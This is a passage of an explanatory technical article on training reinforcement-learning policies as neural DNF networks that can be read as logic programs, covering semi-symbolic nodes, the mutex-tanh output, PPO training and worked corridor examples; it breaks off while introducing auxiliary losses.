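# Reinforcement-learning policies trained as neural networks and read as logic programs

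## Policies, actor-critic training and logic programs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. The agent learns a policy, which maps what it observes to a probability for each action. Most current systems store the policy as the numerical weights of a neural network. In a smaller line of work, part of neuro-symbolic learning, researchers build networks whose units behave like the logical operations AND and OR. They can train such a network in the usual way and then write its policy out as a logic program, which is a list of if-then rules.

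A very small task shows what they are after. Picture a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts in cell 0, has to reach cell 3, and can go left or right. In cell 1 the controls are switched, so that "left" moves the agent right and "right" moves it left. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, trained a network of the AND-and-OR kind on this corridor and extracted two rules from it:

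```
action(left) :- in_s_1.
action(right) :- not in_s_1.
```

The policy is to go left in cell 1 and right in every other cell. An ordinary network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), was also trained for comparison. It has one input per cell, four hidden units and two outputs, for a total of 30 weights and biases. The MLP also reaches the goal in three steps, but a reader would have to run it on every cell to discover that cell 1 is the exception. That is easy with four cells but impractical with millions of possible observations, where a short list of rules would be useful.

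### States, observations and policies

A state is a full description of the agent's situation. At each time step the agent takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the goal of training is to maximize the expected return. In the corridor every step has a reward of −1, so the shortest route has a return of −3. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divides policies into the usual two kinds. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, and a stochastic policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions.

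*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) restates the standard result that when an agent sees the whole state, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless (it depends only on the current state). The two-rule program above is a policy of this sort.

Often, though, the agent receives only an observation, which carries part of the information in the state. Suppose the corridor agent no longer sees its cell number and senses only whether there is a wall on its left or right. Cell 0 has a wall on the left. Cells 1 and 2 have no wall on either side, so they look the same, and a deterministic memoryless policy must choose the same action in both. Neither choice ever gets the agent to the goal. If the policy chooses "right", the agent steps from cell 1 back to cell 0 and shuttles between the two forever. If it chooses "left", the agent moves from cell 1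 to cell 2, then back to cell 1, and repeats this forever.

A coin toss fixes this. Let the agent always go right in cell 0, and in the two look-alike cells go right with probability *p*. Write E₁ and E₂ for the expected number of steps still to go from cells 1 and 2. Then

$$E_1 = 1 + p(1 + E_1) + (1-p)E_2, \qquad E_2 = 1 + (1-p)E_1,$$

and substituting the second equation into the first gives E₁ = 2/(p(1−p)). This is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 8, so the agent needs nine steps on average from the start. Nine is a lot worse than three and a lot better than never. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) works through a more extreme toy problem, in which the agent observes nothing at all, and there the best memoryless policy takes one of its two actions with a probability of about 0.39.

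The randomness here makes up for missing memory. An agent that could count its own steps would finish by going right, left, right. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) lists several studies in which stochastic memoryless policies beat deterministic ones, but it also cites 2023 experiments by Cohen and Parmentier that cast doubt on how general the pattern is. It also cites a 2008 proof by Yu and Bertsekas that deterministic policies with a finite history can come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy. The case for stochastic policies is therefore strongest for agents without memory. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, finding a globally optimal stochastic policy of this kind is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Gradient methods instead improve a policy in small steps and may not reach the best one.

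### Training an actor and a critic

Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The actor is the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. The critic estimates V(s), the expected return from state s, and is needed only during training.

The critic gives the training algorithm something to compare each outcome with. In its simplest form the comparison, known as the advantage, is

$$\hat{A} = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

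where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Take the fully observed corridor with γ = 1, and suppose the critic already has the right values for the shortest route: −3 for cell 0 and −2 for cell 1. Going right from cell 0 has an advantage of −1 − 2 + 3 = 0, which is as good as expected. Going left bumps the agent against the wall and leaves it in cell 0, for an advantage of −1 − 3 + 3 = −1. The algorithm then changes the actor's weights so that "left" becomes less probable in cell 0. Meanwhile the critic's own weights change so as to shrink the squared error of its predictions.

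How large should each change be? Data from the environment is expensive, so one would like to use every batch several times. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that doing this with the plain policy-gradient objective often leads to destructively large updates. Their remedy, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), starts from the ratio between the new and the old probability of the action that the agent took:

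$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Here π_old is the policy that collected the data, and π_new is the policy as the update reshapes it. The ratio is 1 before the update begins. PPO then maximises the average, over all samples in the batch, of

$$\min\left(\rho\hat{A},\ \bar{\rho}\hat{A}\right), \qquad \bar{\rho} = \max\left(1-\epsilon,\ \min(\rho,\ 1+\epsilon)\right),$$

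where ρ̄ is the clipped ratio: it equals ρ as long as ρ lies between 1−ε and 1+ε, and otherwise it equals whichever of those two limits is nearer. A typical ε is 0.2.

For example, if an update makes an action with an advantage of +2 1.5 times as probable as before, the unclipped term is 3 and the clipped term is 2.4. The minimum stays at 2.4 however much further the probability rises, so this sample stops pushing it up. If the update instead halves the action's probability, the unclipped term is 1 and the clipped term is 1.6. The minimum is now the unclipped term, which still depends on the weights, so its gradient pushes the probability back up. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to overshoot while still allowing mistakes to be corrected. It doesn't strictly limit the ratio, because other samples in the batch can still move it past the boundary.

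Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty, mostly because training failed badly on one task.

Each round of PPO runs the current policy to collect data, estimates the advantages, and updates the actor and critic over several passes through the data. The next round starts with the new policy. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular algorithms of its type, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes it as the method to improve on. PPO is useful for rule-based policies because it places few constraints on the actor's internal design. The actor has to output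 action probabilities that change smoothly with its weights.

### Atoms, rules and disjunctive normal form

An atom is a basic statement that can be true or false, such as `in_s_1`, which means "the agent is in state 1". A predicate is a property or relation that yields an atom when applied to objects. In the corridor program, `action` is a predicate and `action(left)` is an atom.

A rule has a head and a body, separated by `:-`, which means "if". Commas in the body mean "and". The corridor program is written in answer set programming (ASP), a rule language in which a solver works out which atoms follow from the rules and the known facts. Its second rule means "The action is right if it cannot be shown that the agent is in state 1."

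In ASP, `not a` holds when the program cannot derive `a`, a convention called negation as failure. This is a weaker condition than a proof that `a` is false. If a broken wall sensor reports nothing, `not left_wall_present` holds whether or not there is a wall. ASP also has a stricter negation, which requires an explicit negative fact. Baugh and colleagues note that either choice gives the same result for their translated rules. Every input to those rules is definitely true or definitely false, so no input is ever missing.

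Policies that mix actions need probabilities, and for these Baugh and colleagues use ProbLog, a probabilistic logic language. They extracted this rule from a network trained on the version of the corridor where the agent senses only walls:

```
0.581::action(left); 0.419::action(right) :-
    \+ left_wall_present, \+ right_wall_present.
```

In ProbLog, `\+` means "not" and the semicolon separates alternatives, so the rule can be read as "If there is no wall on the left and none on the right, go left with probability 0.581 or right with probability 0.419." A rule of this form, called an annotated disjunction, lists outcomes of which only one can happen. Here the probabilities add up to 1 and are close to the even split calculated above.

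Several rules may share a head, and then any one of them is enough to make the head true. Suppose an agent should go left when exactly one of two lamps is lit:

```
action(left) :- lamp_1, not lamp_2.
action(left) :- lamp_2, not lamp_1.
```

Each body is an AND of atoms or negated atoms, and the two rules together form an OR of those ANDs, a structure called disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF can express any true-or-false function of a fixed set of atoms, because it can include one AND for each combination of inputs that makes the function true. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a correct DNF can be far too long to read.

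All the rules so far are propositional: they speak of particular facts and contain no variables. First-order rules do contain variables. In a world of stackable blocks, one could write

```
move(X, floor) :- on(X, Y), clear(X).
```

which says of any block X that it may go to the floor if it sits on some block Y and has nothing on top of it. This one line serves for five blocks or for fifty. A propositional program would need a separate rule for every ordered pair of blocks, 20 of them for five blocks and 2,450 for fifty. Relational reinforcement learning, in which agents reason about objects and their relations, relies on rules with variables. The programs that Baugh and colleagues extract are propositional.

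### Continuous weights and discrete rules

Gradient training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the objective, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it. But in a logic program, an atom is either in the body of a rule or not, and a conclusion switches from false to true all at once. A small change on either side of that switch has no effect, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction to move in.

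Trying every candidate rule instead is feasible only for toy problems. In a single AND, each atom can appear plainly, appear negated or be absent, so n atoms allow 3ⁿ possible rule bodies. Baugh and colleagues encode the card game blackjack with 44 inputs, which allows about 10²¹ bodies for one rule. Combining rules increases the number of candidates further.

During training, each connection has a real-valued weight, so PPO can gradually adjust how much an atom counts. Only after training does a rounding step turn each weight that has to become part of a true-or-false rule into one of three values: the atom must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter. Rounding discards how strongly each atom counted, which the policy sometimes depended on.

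### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

A policy made of rules can be read directly. The alternative is to leave the policy opaque and explain it after training, for instance by fitting a simpler model that imitates it. Among the papers Saulières collected, up to 2024, 54 learn an understandable policy directly and 34 train an understandable model to imitate an opaque one. Rules are used in 12 papers in the first group but only 2 in the second, where decision trees are the most common choice.

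Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. Her main reason is that an added explanation may not be faithful to the model. If it agreed with the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. If it disagrees on some inputs, it is wrong about those, and the reader usually can't tell which they are. Baugh and colleagues cite her paper for the view that inherently interpretable models are safer.

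One objection to requiring readable policies is that they may perform worse. The requirement rules out every policy that doesn't fit the readable form, and one of those might have been the best. In medicine, for example, a policy that doctors can read is not obviously safer than an unreadable one that treats patients better. The loss in performance, if any, depends on the task, and only experiments can measure it.

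Networks of the AND-and-OR kind also don't fit neatly among the inherently interpretable models that Rudin recommends. Baugh and colleagues describe the extracted programs as close approximations of the trained models, and for deterministic policies they prove an exact match only with the rounded network. Someone who runs the program or the rounded network is therefore using a policy that people can read, but if they run the original network and keep the program as documentation, the program is an explanation added afterwards and may be wrong in places.

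## A network node that behaves like AND or OR

The corridor rules came from a network of semi-symbolic nodes, which Cingillioglu and Russo (2021) introduced in *pix2rule* for a system that learns rules from images. A semi-symbolic node is an ordinary neural-network unit, except that its bias is calculated from its weights instead of being learned freely. This makes the unit behave like an AND or an OR.

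### One node

Each input x_i represents an atom and lies between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means true, −1 means false, 0 means unknown, and the values in between are weaker degrees of belief. The node has one weight w_i per input, and its output is

$$y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big).$$

The sum in the brackets, including the bias, is the raw output. The tanh function squeezes it into the range between −1 and 1 without changing its sign, so the result can be the input of another node. An output above 0 counts as true, and any other output counts as false. Setting δ to 1 makes the node behave like AND, and setting it to −1 makes it behave like OR.

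A positive weight means that the atom should be true, a negative weight means that it should be false, and a weight of 0 means that it doesn't matter, so the node needs no separate component for negation.

Many fuzzy logics put truth values between 0 and 1 instead, and commonly compute AND by multiplying them. Cingillioglu and Russo avoided this because the gradient vanishes as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs at 0.5 each, a small change in one input is multiplied by the other 19, so the product changes by only about two millionths as much. In a weighted sum, a change in one input is multiplied only by that input's weight, however many other inputs there are.

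The bias follows from two conditions on an AND: it should be true when all its atoms hold and false when one of them fails. Suppose that n atoms have weights of the same size w, and that an atom "holds" when it has the truth value that the sign of its weight calls for. If all n atoms hold, each contributes +w and the weighted sum is nw. If one fails, its contribution switches from +w to −w, so the sum drops by 2w. Now require a raw output of z in the first case and −z in the second:

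$$nw + \beta = z, \qquad nw - 2w + \beta = -z.$$

Adding the equations gives β = w − nw, and subtracting them gives z = w. Since w is the largest weight and nw is the sum of the weights, the expression for β is the formula above with δ = 1. Each further false atom lowers the raw output by 2w.

(The derivation in *pix2rule* takes a slightly different route. It counts a failed atom as a loss of w instead of 2w, gets w/2 − nw, and then replaces the first term with the largest weight. Counting the full switch makes the replacement unnecessary.)

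For an OR, the raw output should be −z when every atom fails and z when exactly one holds. The same steps then give β = nw − w, which is the formula with δ = −1. Both derivations assume equal weights. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) shows that with unequal weights, an AND node can output true even when an atom with a small weight fails.

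Take a node with weights (6, −6, 0). The largest absolute weight is 6 and the absolute weights add up to 12, so the bias is 6 − 12 = −6 for an AND and +6 for an OR. Atom 3 has no effect, which reduces the eight possible inputs to four cases:

| Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Weighted sum | Raw output as AND | Raw output as OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| true | true | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| false | false | 0 | −6 | 6 |
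| false | true | −12 | −18 | −6 |

The AND is true only in the first row, where atom 1 holds and atom 2 does not. As a rule it reads

```
c :- a_1, not a_2.
```

The OR is false only in the last row and needs two rules:

```
c :- a_1.
c :- not a_2.
```

In this table, the raw output is never between −6 and 6. Since tanh(6) is about 0.99999, the node's output is practically 1 or −1, which is why thresholding uses the value 6.

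A node with a single non-zero weight has a bias of 0, so AND and OR are the same for one atom. If atoms 1 and 2 are both unknown, the weighted sum is 0 and only the bias remains, which makes the AND false and the OR true. Cingillioglu and Russo note that this agrees with Łukasiewicz logic, an older logic with more than two truth values.

### Two layers

A layer of AND nodes followed by a layer of OR nodes makes a neural DNF. The agent that should go left when exactly one of two lamps is lit needs two AND nodes, with weights (6, −6) and (−6, 6), and one OR node with weights (6, 6). If only lamp 1 is lit, the AND nodes have raw outputs of 6 and −18, so the OR node receives about 1 and −1. Its weighted sum is 0 and its bias is +6, so its raw output is 6, which means true. If both lamps are lit, both AND nodes have a raw output of −6, so the OR node receives −1 from each and its raw output is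 −12 + 6 = −6, which means false.

An AND node's weight in an OR node can also be negative, in which case the rule uses the negation of that AND. Any atom may appear in any rule, and the designer doesn't need to write rule templates. The designer does have to choose the number of AND nodes, which limits how many different rule bodies the network can represent.

This has the same layout as an MLP with one hidden layer. It has the same kinds of connections and the same tanh function, so standard gradient methods can train it.

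### Raising δ during training

Between the settings for AND and OR, the node outputs true when enough of its atoms hold. Marcondes, Alves and Hashimoto (2026), in *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters*, replaced tanh with a hard true-or-false step and worked out what a node with equal weights computes. At δ = 1, a node with five atoms outputs true only if all five hold. The minimum falls to four at δ = 1/2, three at δ = 0, two at δ = −1/2 and one at δ = −1.

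During training, δ starts near the middle of this range, usually at 0.1 for AND nodes and −0.1 for OR nodes, and moves towards the ends. An AND node that weighted all 44 blackjack inputs equally would need at least 25 of them to be true at δ = 0.1, and all 44 at δ = 1.

Starting at δ = 1 makes training difficult because almost no observation satisfies a long AND. If each of the 44 inputs has a weight of 0.1 and half of the atoms hold, the weighted sum is 0. At δ = 0.1, the bias is −0.43 and the slope of tanh is about 0.84. At δ = 1, the bias is −4.3 and the slope is about 0.0007. The gradient for the node's weights is multiplied by this slope, so it is more than a thousand times smaller at δ = 1. The node's output is also close to −1 on nearly every observation, so it gives the OR layer little information for distinguishing them. Baugh and colleagues warn that a model may fail to learn any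 rules if training starts with the logical bias at full strength.

Their schedule for the size of δ at training iteration i is

$$\delta_i = \delta_0\, r^{m}, \qquad m = \left\lfloor \frac{i-d}{s} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

where δ₀ is the starting value, d is a delay before the first increase, s is the number of iterations between increases, and r is the growth factor. For the four-cell corridor they used δ₀ = 0.1, d = 30, s = 5 and r = 1.1. So δ goes up to 0.11 at iteration 30 and then grows by 10% every five iterations. The 25th increase, at iteration 150, would take it to 1.08, so an implementation has to cap it at 1. Their other settings work out to about 195 iterations in total, which leaves roughly the last 45 for training at full logical bias. Blackjack had a slower schedule that reaches 1 at iteration 340 of about 585.

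Increasing δ gradually doesn't always help. When Cingillioglu and Russo trained on only 100 images, accuracy dipped as δ approached 1. They suggest that an overfitted network almost has to relearn the task at that point.

Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023) report a worse case in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*. They trained a neural DNF to assign any of 22 anomaly labels to space shuttle reports, and measured it with macro F1, an accuracy score averaged over the labels, where 1 is perfect. The network reached about 0.45 while δ was small, compared with 0.545 for an MLP. Once δ passed about 0.5, the score fell and never recovered, and the trained network scored 0.094 on the test set.

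They suspect that the reports contain few general patterns, and they attribute the better results of decision trees on the same data to overfitting. That explanation is hard to accept, because the trees also did better on test reports not used in training. The network did fairly well on this task until the logical bias became strong, so at least part of the loss in performance comes from forcing the nodes to act as ANDs and ORs.

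### Comparison with symbolic rule learners

Earlier programs such as ILASP and FastLAS learn rules without a neural network, by searching directly for a set of ASP rules that fits the examples. Cingillioglu and Russo compared the neural DNF with both on a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by labelled links. The learner is given example graphs, each marked true if it contains at least one of several hidden patterns and false otherwise, and has to work out the patterns. Each pattern corresponds to one rule, in which every possible property or link can be required, forbidden or left out. Training used 2,000 graphs and testing used 1,000.

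The rules contain variables because a pattern may occur anywhere in a graph. The network applies the same AND nodes to every way of matching points to variables and keeps the highest result. Its designers gave it the right number of variables and a fixed number of rules.

| Difficulty | Average rule length | Network | Network after rounding | FastLAS | ILASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 atoms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
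| Medium | 37 atoms | 1.00 | 0.99 | unfinished after 16 hours | no result |
| Hard | 51 atoms | 1.00 | 0.99 | no result | no result |

The figures are median test accuracies. "After rounding" means after pruning and thresholding, when the network corresponds exactly to a list of rules. On the easy puzzles FastLAS was the fastest, with a median time of 30, compared with 127 for the network and 3,336 for ILASP (the paper gives no unit, but seconds seem likely). The network's time hardly changed with difficulty because it always trained for a fixed number of updates. More importantly, the same number of updates was enough for rules of 50 atoms.

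The evidence against the symbolic learners is weaker than the table suggests. According to one caption, both timed out on the harder puzzles. But according to the main text, they could be run only on the easy ones, because they can't save their progress and so didn't suit the shared computers. The only harder run the text describes is a 16-hour attempt with FastLAS on a separate machine.

The network also stayed accurate despite some errors in the training data. With 15% of the truth values in the training graphs flipped at random, its accuracy on the easy puzzles was 0.89 before rounding and 1.00 after, probably because pruning against clean validation data removed incorrect connections. With 30% flipped, rounding lowered accuracy on the hard puzzles from 0.87 to 0.74.

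### When exactly one output should be true

The graph puzzle has a single true-or-false answer. A neural DNF with several outputs has one OR node for each, and its design allows more than one of them to be true at once. This is fine for the shuttle reports, which can have several labels, but it is a problem when the network has to name one species of bird or choose one action.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification, does not fix this. It applies softmax, which turns the raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss falls as the probability of the correct class rises. The loss therefore depends only on the differences between the raw outputs. Baugh and colleagues gave an example with raw outputs of −2, 1.5 and 3, where the third class is correct. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.006, 0.181 and 0.813, so the loss is low. But tanh gives −0.964, 0.905 and 0.995,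 so the second and third classes both count as true.

The same thing happened when they trained a plain neural DNF on a dataset of bird species. The highest output was always the right species. They also computed the Jaccard index, which divides the number of correctly named species by the number that are either named or correct. It was 0.333 with 3 species, 0.100 with 10 and 0.005 with 200. Those are 1/3, 1/10 and 1/200, the scores a network would get if it named every species for every bird.

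Their remedy, the neural DNF-EO (for "exactly one"), adds a third layer during training. This layer has one AND node per class, with a fixed weight of −6 from every other class, which encodes the rule "this class is true if no other class is." With three classes, each node has a bias of −6. Suppose the third class is correct. If the OR layer makes only that class true, the nodes' raw outputs are −6, −6 and 6, and the loss is almost zero. If it makes both the second and third classes true, the outputs are −18, −6 and −6. Softmax then gives the second and third classes a probability of one half each, and the loss is 0.69. To lower the loss, training has to make the second class false. After training, the extra layer can be removed because the OR layer has learned to make one class true at a time.

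On the bird data this worked for every number of species, until the weights were rounded. The table gives the Jaccard index on the test set:

| Species | DNF-EO before rounding | Rules extracted from it | FastLAS rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.636 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.225 | out of memory |

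The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the network had already seen every attribute list in the test. To remove noise, the researchers had given all birds of a species the same list of attributes in both the training and test sets. FastLAS, where it could finish, also produced better rules than the network. The network's advantage was that it could still be trained with 200 species, but the rules extracted from it were then mostly wrong.

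Most reinforcement-learning tasks with discrete actions have far fewer than 200 choices, and in 2023 the researchers proposed the neural DNF-EO for learning policies. But its outputs can only be read as true or false, and an agent that senses only walls has to choose its actions with some randomness. For the neural DNF-MT, Baugh and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed layer with the mutex-tanh function, which also gives a probability for each action.

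## Training a rule-based actor with PPO

PPO requires an actor that gives each action a probability, but to be read as a logic program, the actor must mark a single action as true and the rest as false. Baugh and colleagues wanted the same network to do both, so they stated two properties that its outputs should have.

### The two exclusivity properties

Probabilistic mutual exclusivity means that the action probabilities sum to 1. Every actor needs this, because the agent draws one action from the distribution at each step.

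Logical mutual exclusivity means that exactly one output counts as true. The actor needs it only where the best policy is deterministic. Even there, gradient training gives the best action a probability close to 1, not exactly 1, so the true-or-false program represents the nearest deterministic policy. Where the best policy chooses randomly among actions, as in the corridor with wall sensors, there is no single right action to mark as true.

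A plain neural DNF has neither property. Its outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the natural probability for an output y is (y + 1)/2. In the earlier example with three classes, where two outputs counted as true, the tanh values map to 0.018, 0.953 and 0.998, which sum to 1.97. Each tanh value depends only on its own raw output, so nothing in the network makes one fall when another rises.

The extra layer of the neural DNF-EO handles logical exclusivity, but its outputs are still separate tanh values. If the OR layer makes exactly one of three classes true, the mapped outputs of the extra layer sum to almost 1. If it makes two classes true, they sum to almost 0, and if it makes none true, they sum to almost 3. The layer therefore gives the correct sum when the network has already settled on one action, but this doesn't help a policy that spreads probability over several actions.

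### The mutex-tanh function

The neural DNF-MT keeps tanh for its AND nodes and changes only what happens after the OR nodes. Write d for the list of raw outputs from the OR layer, one per action. The new output for action k is

$$\tilde{y}_k = \text{mutex-tanh}(d)_k = 2\,\text{softmax}(d)_k - 1, \qquad \text{softmax}(d)_k = \frac{e^{d_k}}{\sum_i e^{d_i}}.$$

Softmax values lie between 0 and 1, so these outputs lie between −1 and 1, like those of every other node. The same mapping as before then gives the probability:

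$$p_k = \frac{\tilde{y}_k + 1}{2} = \frac{2\,\text{softmax}(d)_k - 1 + 1}{2} = \text{softmax}(d)_k.$$

The probabilities therefore sum to 1 whatever the weights are. For PPO, the actor ends in an ordinary softmax, as an MLP actor with a few discrete actions usually does. Rescaling the probabilities to the range from −1 to 1 has no effect on training and only puts the output on the belief scale of the other nodes, where 0 corresponds to a probability of one half.

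With two actions, the formula simplifies to tanh((d₁ − d₂)/2) for action 1, so only the gap between the raw outputs matters.

For the true-or-false reading, Baugh and colleagues apply a separate tanh to the same raw outputs. Action k counts as true if

$$\hat{y}_k = \tanh(d_k) > 0.$$

Here tanh(d_k) is a better choice than the mutex-tanh output because the conclusion of a rule has to follow from the bodies of the rules for that one action. This value depends on a single OR node and the AND nodes that feed it, so that node can become a set of rules of its own. The mutex-tanh output depends on the raw outputs of all the actions. It would prevent two actions from both counting as true, since it is above 0 only for an action with a probability above one half.

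The price is that the two readings can disagree. Here are two pairs of raw outputs for an agent with two actions:

| Raw outputs | Probabilities | tanh values | Actions that count as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.9999 and 0.995 | both |
| 1 and −1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.76 and −0.76 | only action 1 |

The gap is 2 in both rows, so the agent behaves identically. PPO uses only the probabilities, so it does not favor either row. Unless something else in training prevents it, a well-trained actor could easily end up with an almost deterministic policy and outputs that count as true for every action.

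### The agreement loss

Baugh and colleagues supply that pressure with an extra term in the training loss, the last of four that they add. It is called the agreement loss here because it rewards agreement between the two readings. Let q_k = (tanh(d_k) + 1)/2 be the probability that the separate tanh would suggest for action k. The loss is

$$L^{(4)} = -\sum_k \Big[p_k \ln q_k + (1-p_k)\ln(1-q_k)\Big].$$

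This is the cross-entropy between p_k and q_k, summed over the actions. For fixed p_k, each term is smallest when q_k = p_k.

For raw outputs of 5 and 3, the values of q are 0.99995 and 0.9975, so

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{action 1:}\quad & -0.881\ln 0.99995 - 0.119\ln 0.000045 \approx 0.00 + 1.19,\\
\text{action 2:}\quad & -0.119\ln 0.9975 - 0.881\ln 0.0025 \approx 0.00 + 5.29,
\end{aligned}$$

and the total is about 6.5. Most of it comes from action 2, which the tanh puts at nearly certain although the agent chooses it only 12% of the time.

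For raw outputs of 1 and −1, the values of q are 0.881 and 0.119, the same as the probabilities. Each action then contributes

$$-0.881\ln 0.881 - 0.119\ln 0.119 \approx 0.11 + 0.25 = 0.365,$$

and the total is about 0.73. That is the lowest value possible at these probabilities.

The slope of the loss with respect to d_k, with p_k held fixed, is 2(q_k − p_k). When the raw outputs are 5 and 3, the slopes are 0.24 and 1.76, so training lowers both outputs, and the slope for action 2 is about seven times as large. When the raw outputs are 1 and −1, both slopes are zero. An ordinary network could move from the first pair to the second by subtracting 4 from both output biases. In a semi-symbolic node, the weights determine the bias, so the weights have to change.

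A finished network for the two-rule corridor program shows what the agreement loss favors. One AND node has a weight of 6 on `in_s_1`, and that node's output has a weight of 6 in the OR node for "left" and −6 in the OR node for "right". In cell 1, the raw outputs are almost exactly 6 for "left" and −6 for "right". The probability of "left" is 0.99999, only "left" counts as true, and the agreement loss is about 0.0002.

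The softmax guarantees that the probabilities sum to 1, but the loss only encourages logical exclusivity. Even perfect agreement (q_k = p_k) can leave no action true, because an action then counts as true only if its probability is above one half. If four actions each have a probability of 0.25, for example, none of them is true, and only the probabilistic reading of the policy makes sense.

### Encoding the observation

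At each step, the observation must be encoded as a list of truth values. A state number becomes one input per state, with 1 for the current state and −1 for the others, so cell 1 of the four-cell corridor is (−1, 1, −1, −1). Wall sensors give two inputs, and cell 0 is (1, −1).

In blackjack, the agent observes the sum of its hand, the dealer's visible card, and whether it has an ace that can count as 11. Baugh and colleagues encode all three the same way and join the results into 44 inputs, at most three of which are 1. When the observation is a picture-like grid, a trainable encoder in front of the actor produces the inputs.

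On this scale 0 means "unknown", so false is encoded as −1 rather than the 0 that many networks use. If false were 0, the earlier AND node for "atom 1 and not atom 2" would receive (1, 0) instead of (1, −1) when atom 1 is true and atom 2 is false. Its raw output would be 0 instead of 6, so the conjunction would wrongly count as false.

### One round of training

The encoded observation goes to both the actor and the critic. The actor for the four-cell corridor has four AND nodes and two OR nodes, with 24 weights in total. It has six fewer parameters than the MLP because it learns no separate biases. The critic is an ordinary MLP with 64 hidden units and one output. It has 385 parameters in this task, about 16 times as many as the actor.

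The agent then acts in several copies of the environment at once, drawing each action from the actor's probabilities. In the corridor, eight copies run for 64 steps each, which gives 512 samples. PPO splits these into eight batches and goes through all of them four times, so each round makes 32 small updates.

The settings differ somewhat between tasks. Door Corridor is a small grid world where the agent must turn, open three doors and walk to the end.

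| Setting | Switched-control corridors | Blackjack | Door Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total environment steps | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Environment copies × steps per round | 8 × 64 | 32 × 16 | 8 × 64 |
| Batches × passes per round | 8 × 4 | 16 × 4 | 8 × 4 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| AND nodes | 4 | 64 | 12 |
| Round at which δ reaches 1 | 150 of 195 | 340 of 585 | 290 of 585 |

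Baugh and colleagues used the same PPO settings for the MLP actors they trained for comparison. The table has no column for the fourth task, Taxi, because they found no PPO settings that worked for a neural DNF-MT on that task, so they trained it to imitate an MLP instead.

The algorithm computes each step's advantage as a weighted sum of the one-step advantages (from the formula given earlier) for that step and all later steps in the batch of experience. Each one-step advantage gets 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94 times the weight of the one before it. The 0.99 is the discount factor γ, and the 0.95 is a setting that controls how much the estimate relies on rewards received instead of the critic's predictions. The algorithm then rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

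Unlike PPO with an ordinary actor, this loop gradually increases δ. Each increase changes every bias in the actor, and therefore the policy, without a gradient step, and clipping doesn't limit the change. For example, an AND node with ten weights of size 1 has a bias of −9δ, so when δ goes from 0.90 to 0.99 near the end of the schedule, the bias drops by about 0.8 at once. PPO then has to recover any lost performance before the next increase. These increases happen every five rounds in the corridors and every ten in the other two tasks.

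### The full training loss

The basic PPO loss has three parts:

$$L^{\text{PPO}} = -L^{\text{clip}} + c_1 L^{\text{value}} - c_2 S.$$

PPO maximises the clipped objective L^clip, so L^clip has a minus sign in a loss that training minimises. The paper's equation gives it a plus sign, presumably by mistake, since that would train the actor to avoid good actions. The clipping limit ε is 0.3 in the three tasks above, slightly looser than the typical 0.2.

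L^value is the critic's squared error, with a coefficient c₁ of 1. The algorithm computes this error twice, once with the critic's new estimate and once with that estimate clipped to within 0.3 of the old one, and uses the larger error. For example, if the old estimate for a state was −5, the target is −3, and an update has moved the estimate to −4, the unclipped squared error is 1. The clipped estimate is −4.7, and its squared error of 2.89 becomes the loss. Small changes in the weights don't affect the clipped estimate, so this sample contributes nothing more to the critic's updates in that round.

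S is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. With two actions, it is 0.69 for an even split, 0.365 for probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and 0 for a deterministic policy. Subtracting it from the loss, with a coefficient c₂ of 0.1, encourages the actor to keep trying different actions.

The entropy bonus can affect the final policy. In cell 0 of the corridor with wall sensors, going left only bumps the agent against the wall, yet one trained actor still went left with a probability of 0.041. The bonus is a likely reason, although softmax probabilities never reach exactly 0 even without it.

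The full loss adds the four auxiliary terms, each with its own coefficient:

$$L = L^{\text{PPO}} + \lambda_1 L^{(1)} + \lambda_2 L^{(2)} + \lambda_3 L^{(3)} + \lambda_4 L^{(4)}.$$

The agreement loss is L⁽⁴⁾. The other three push parts of the network towards values that are easy to turn into rules:

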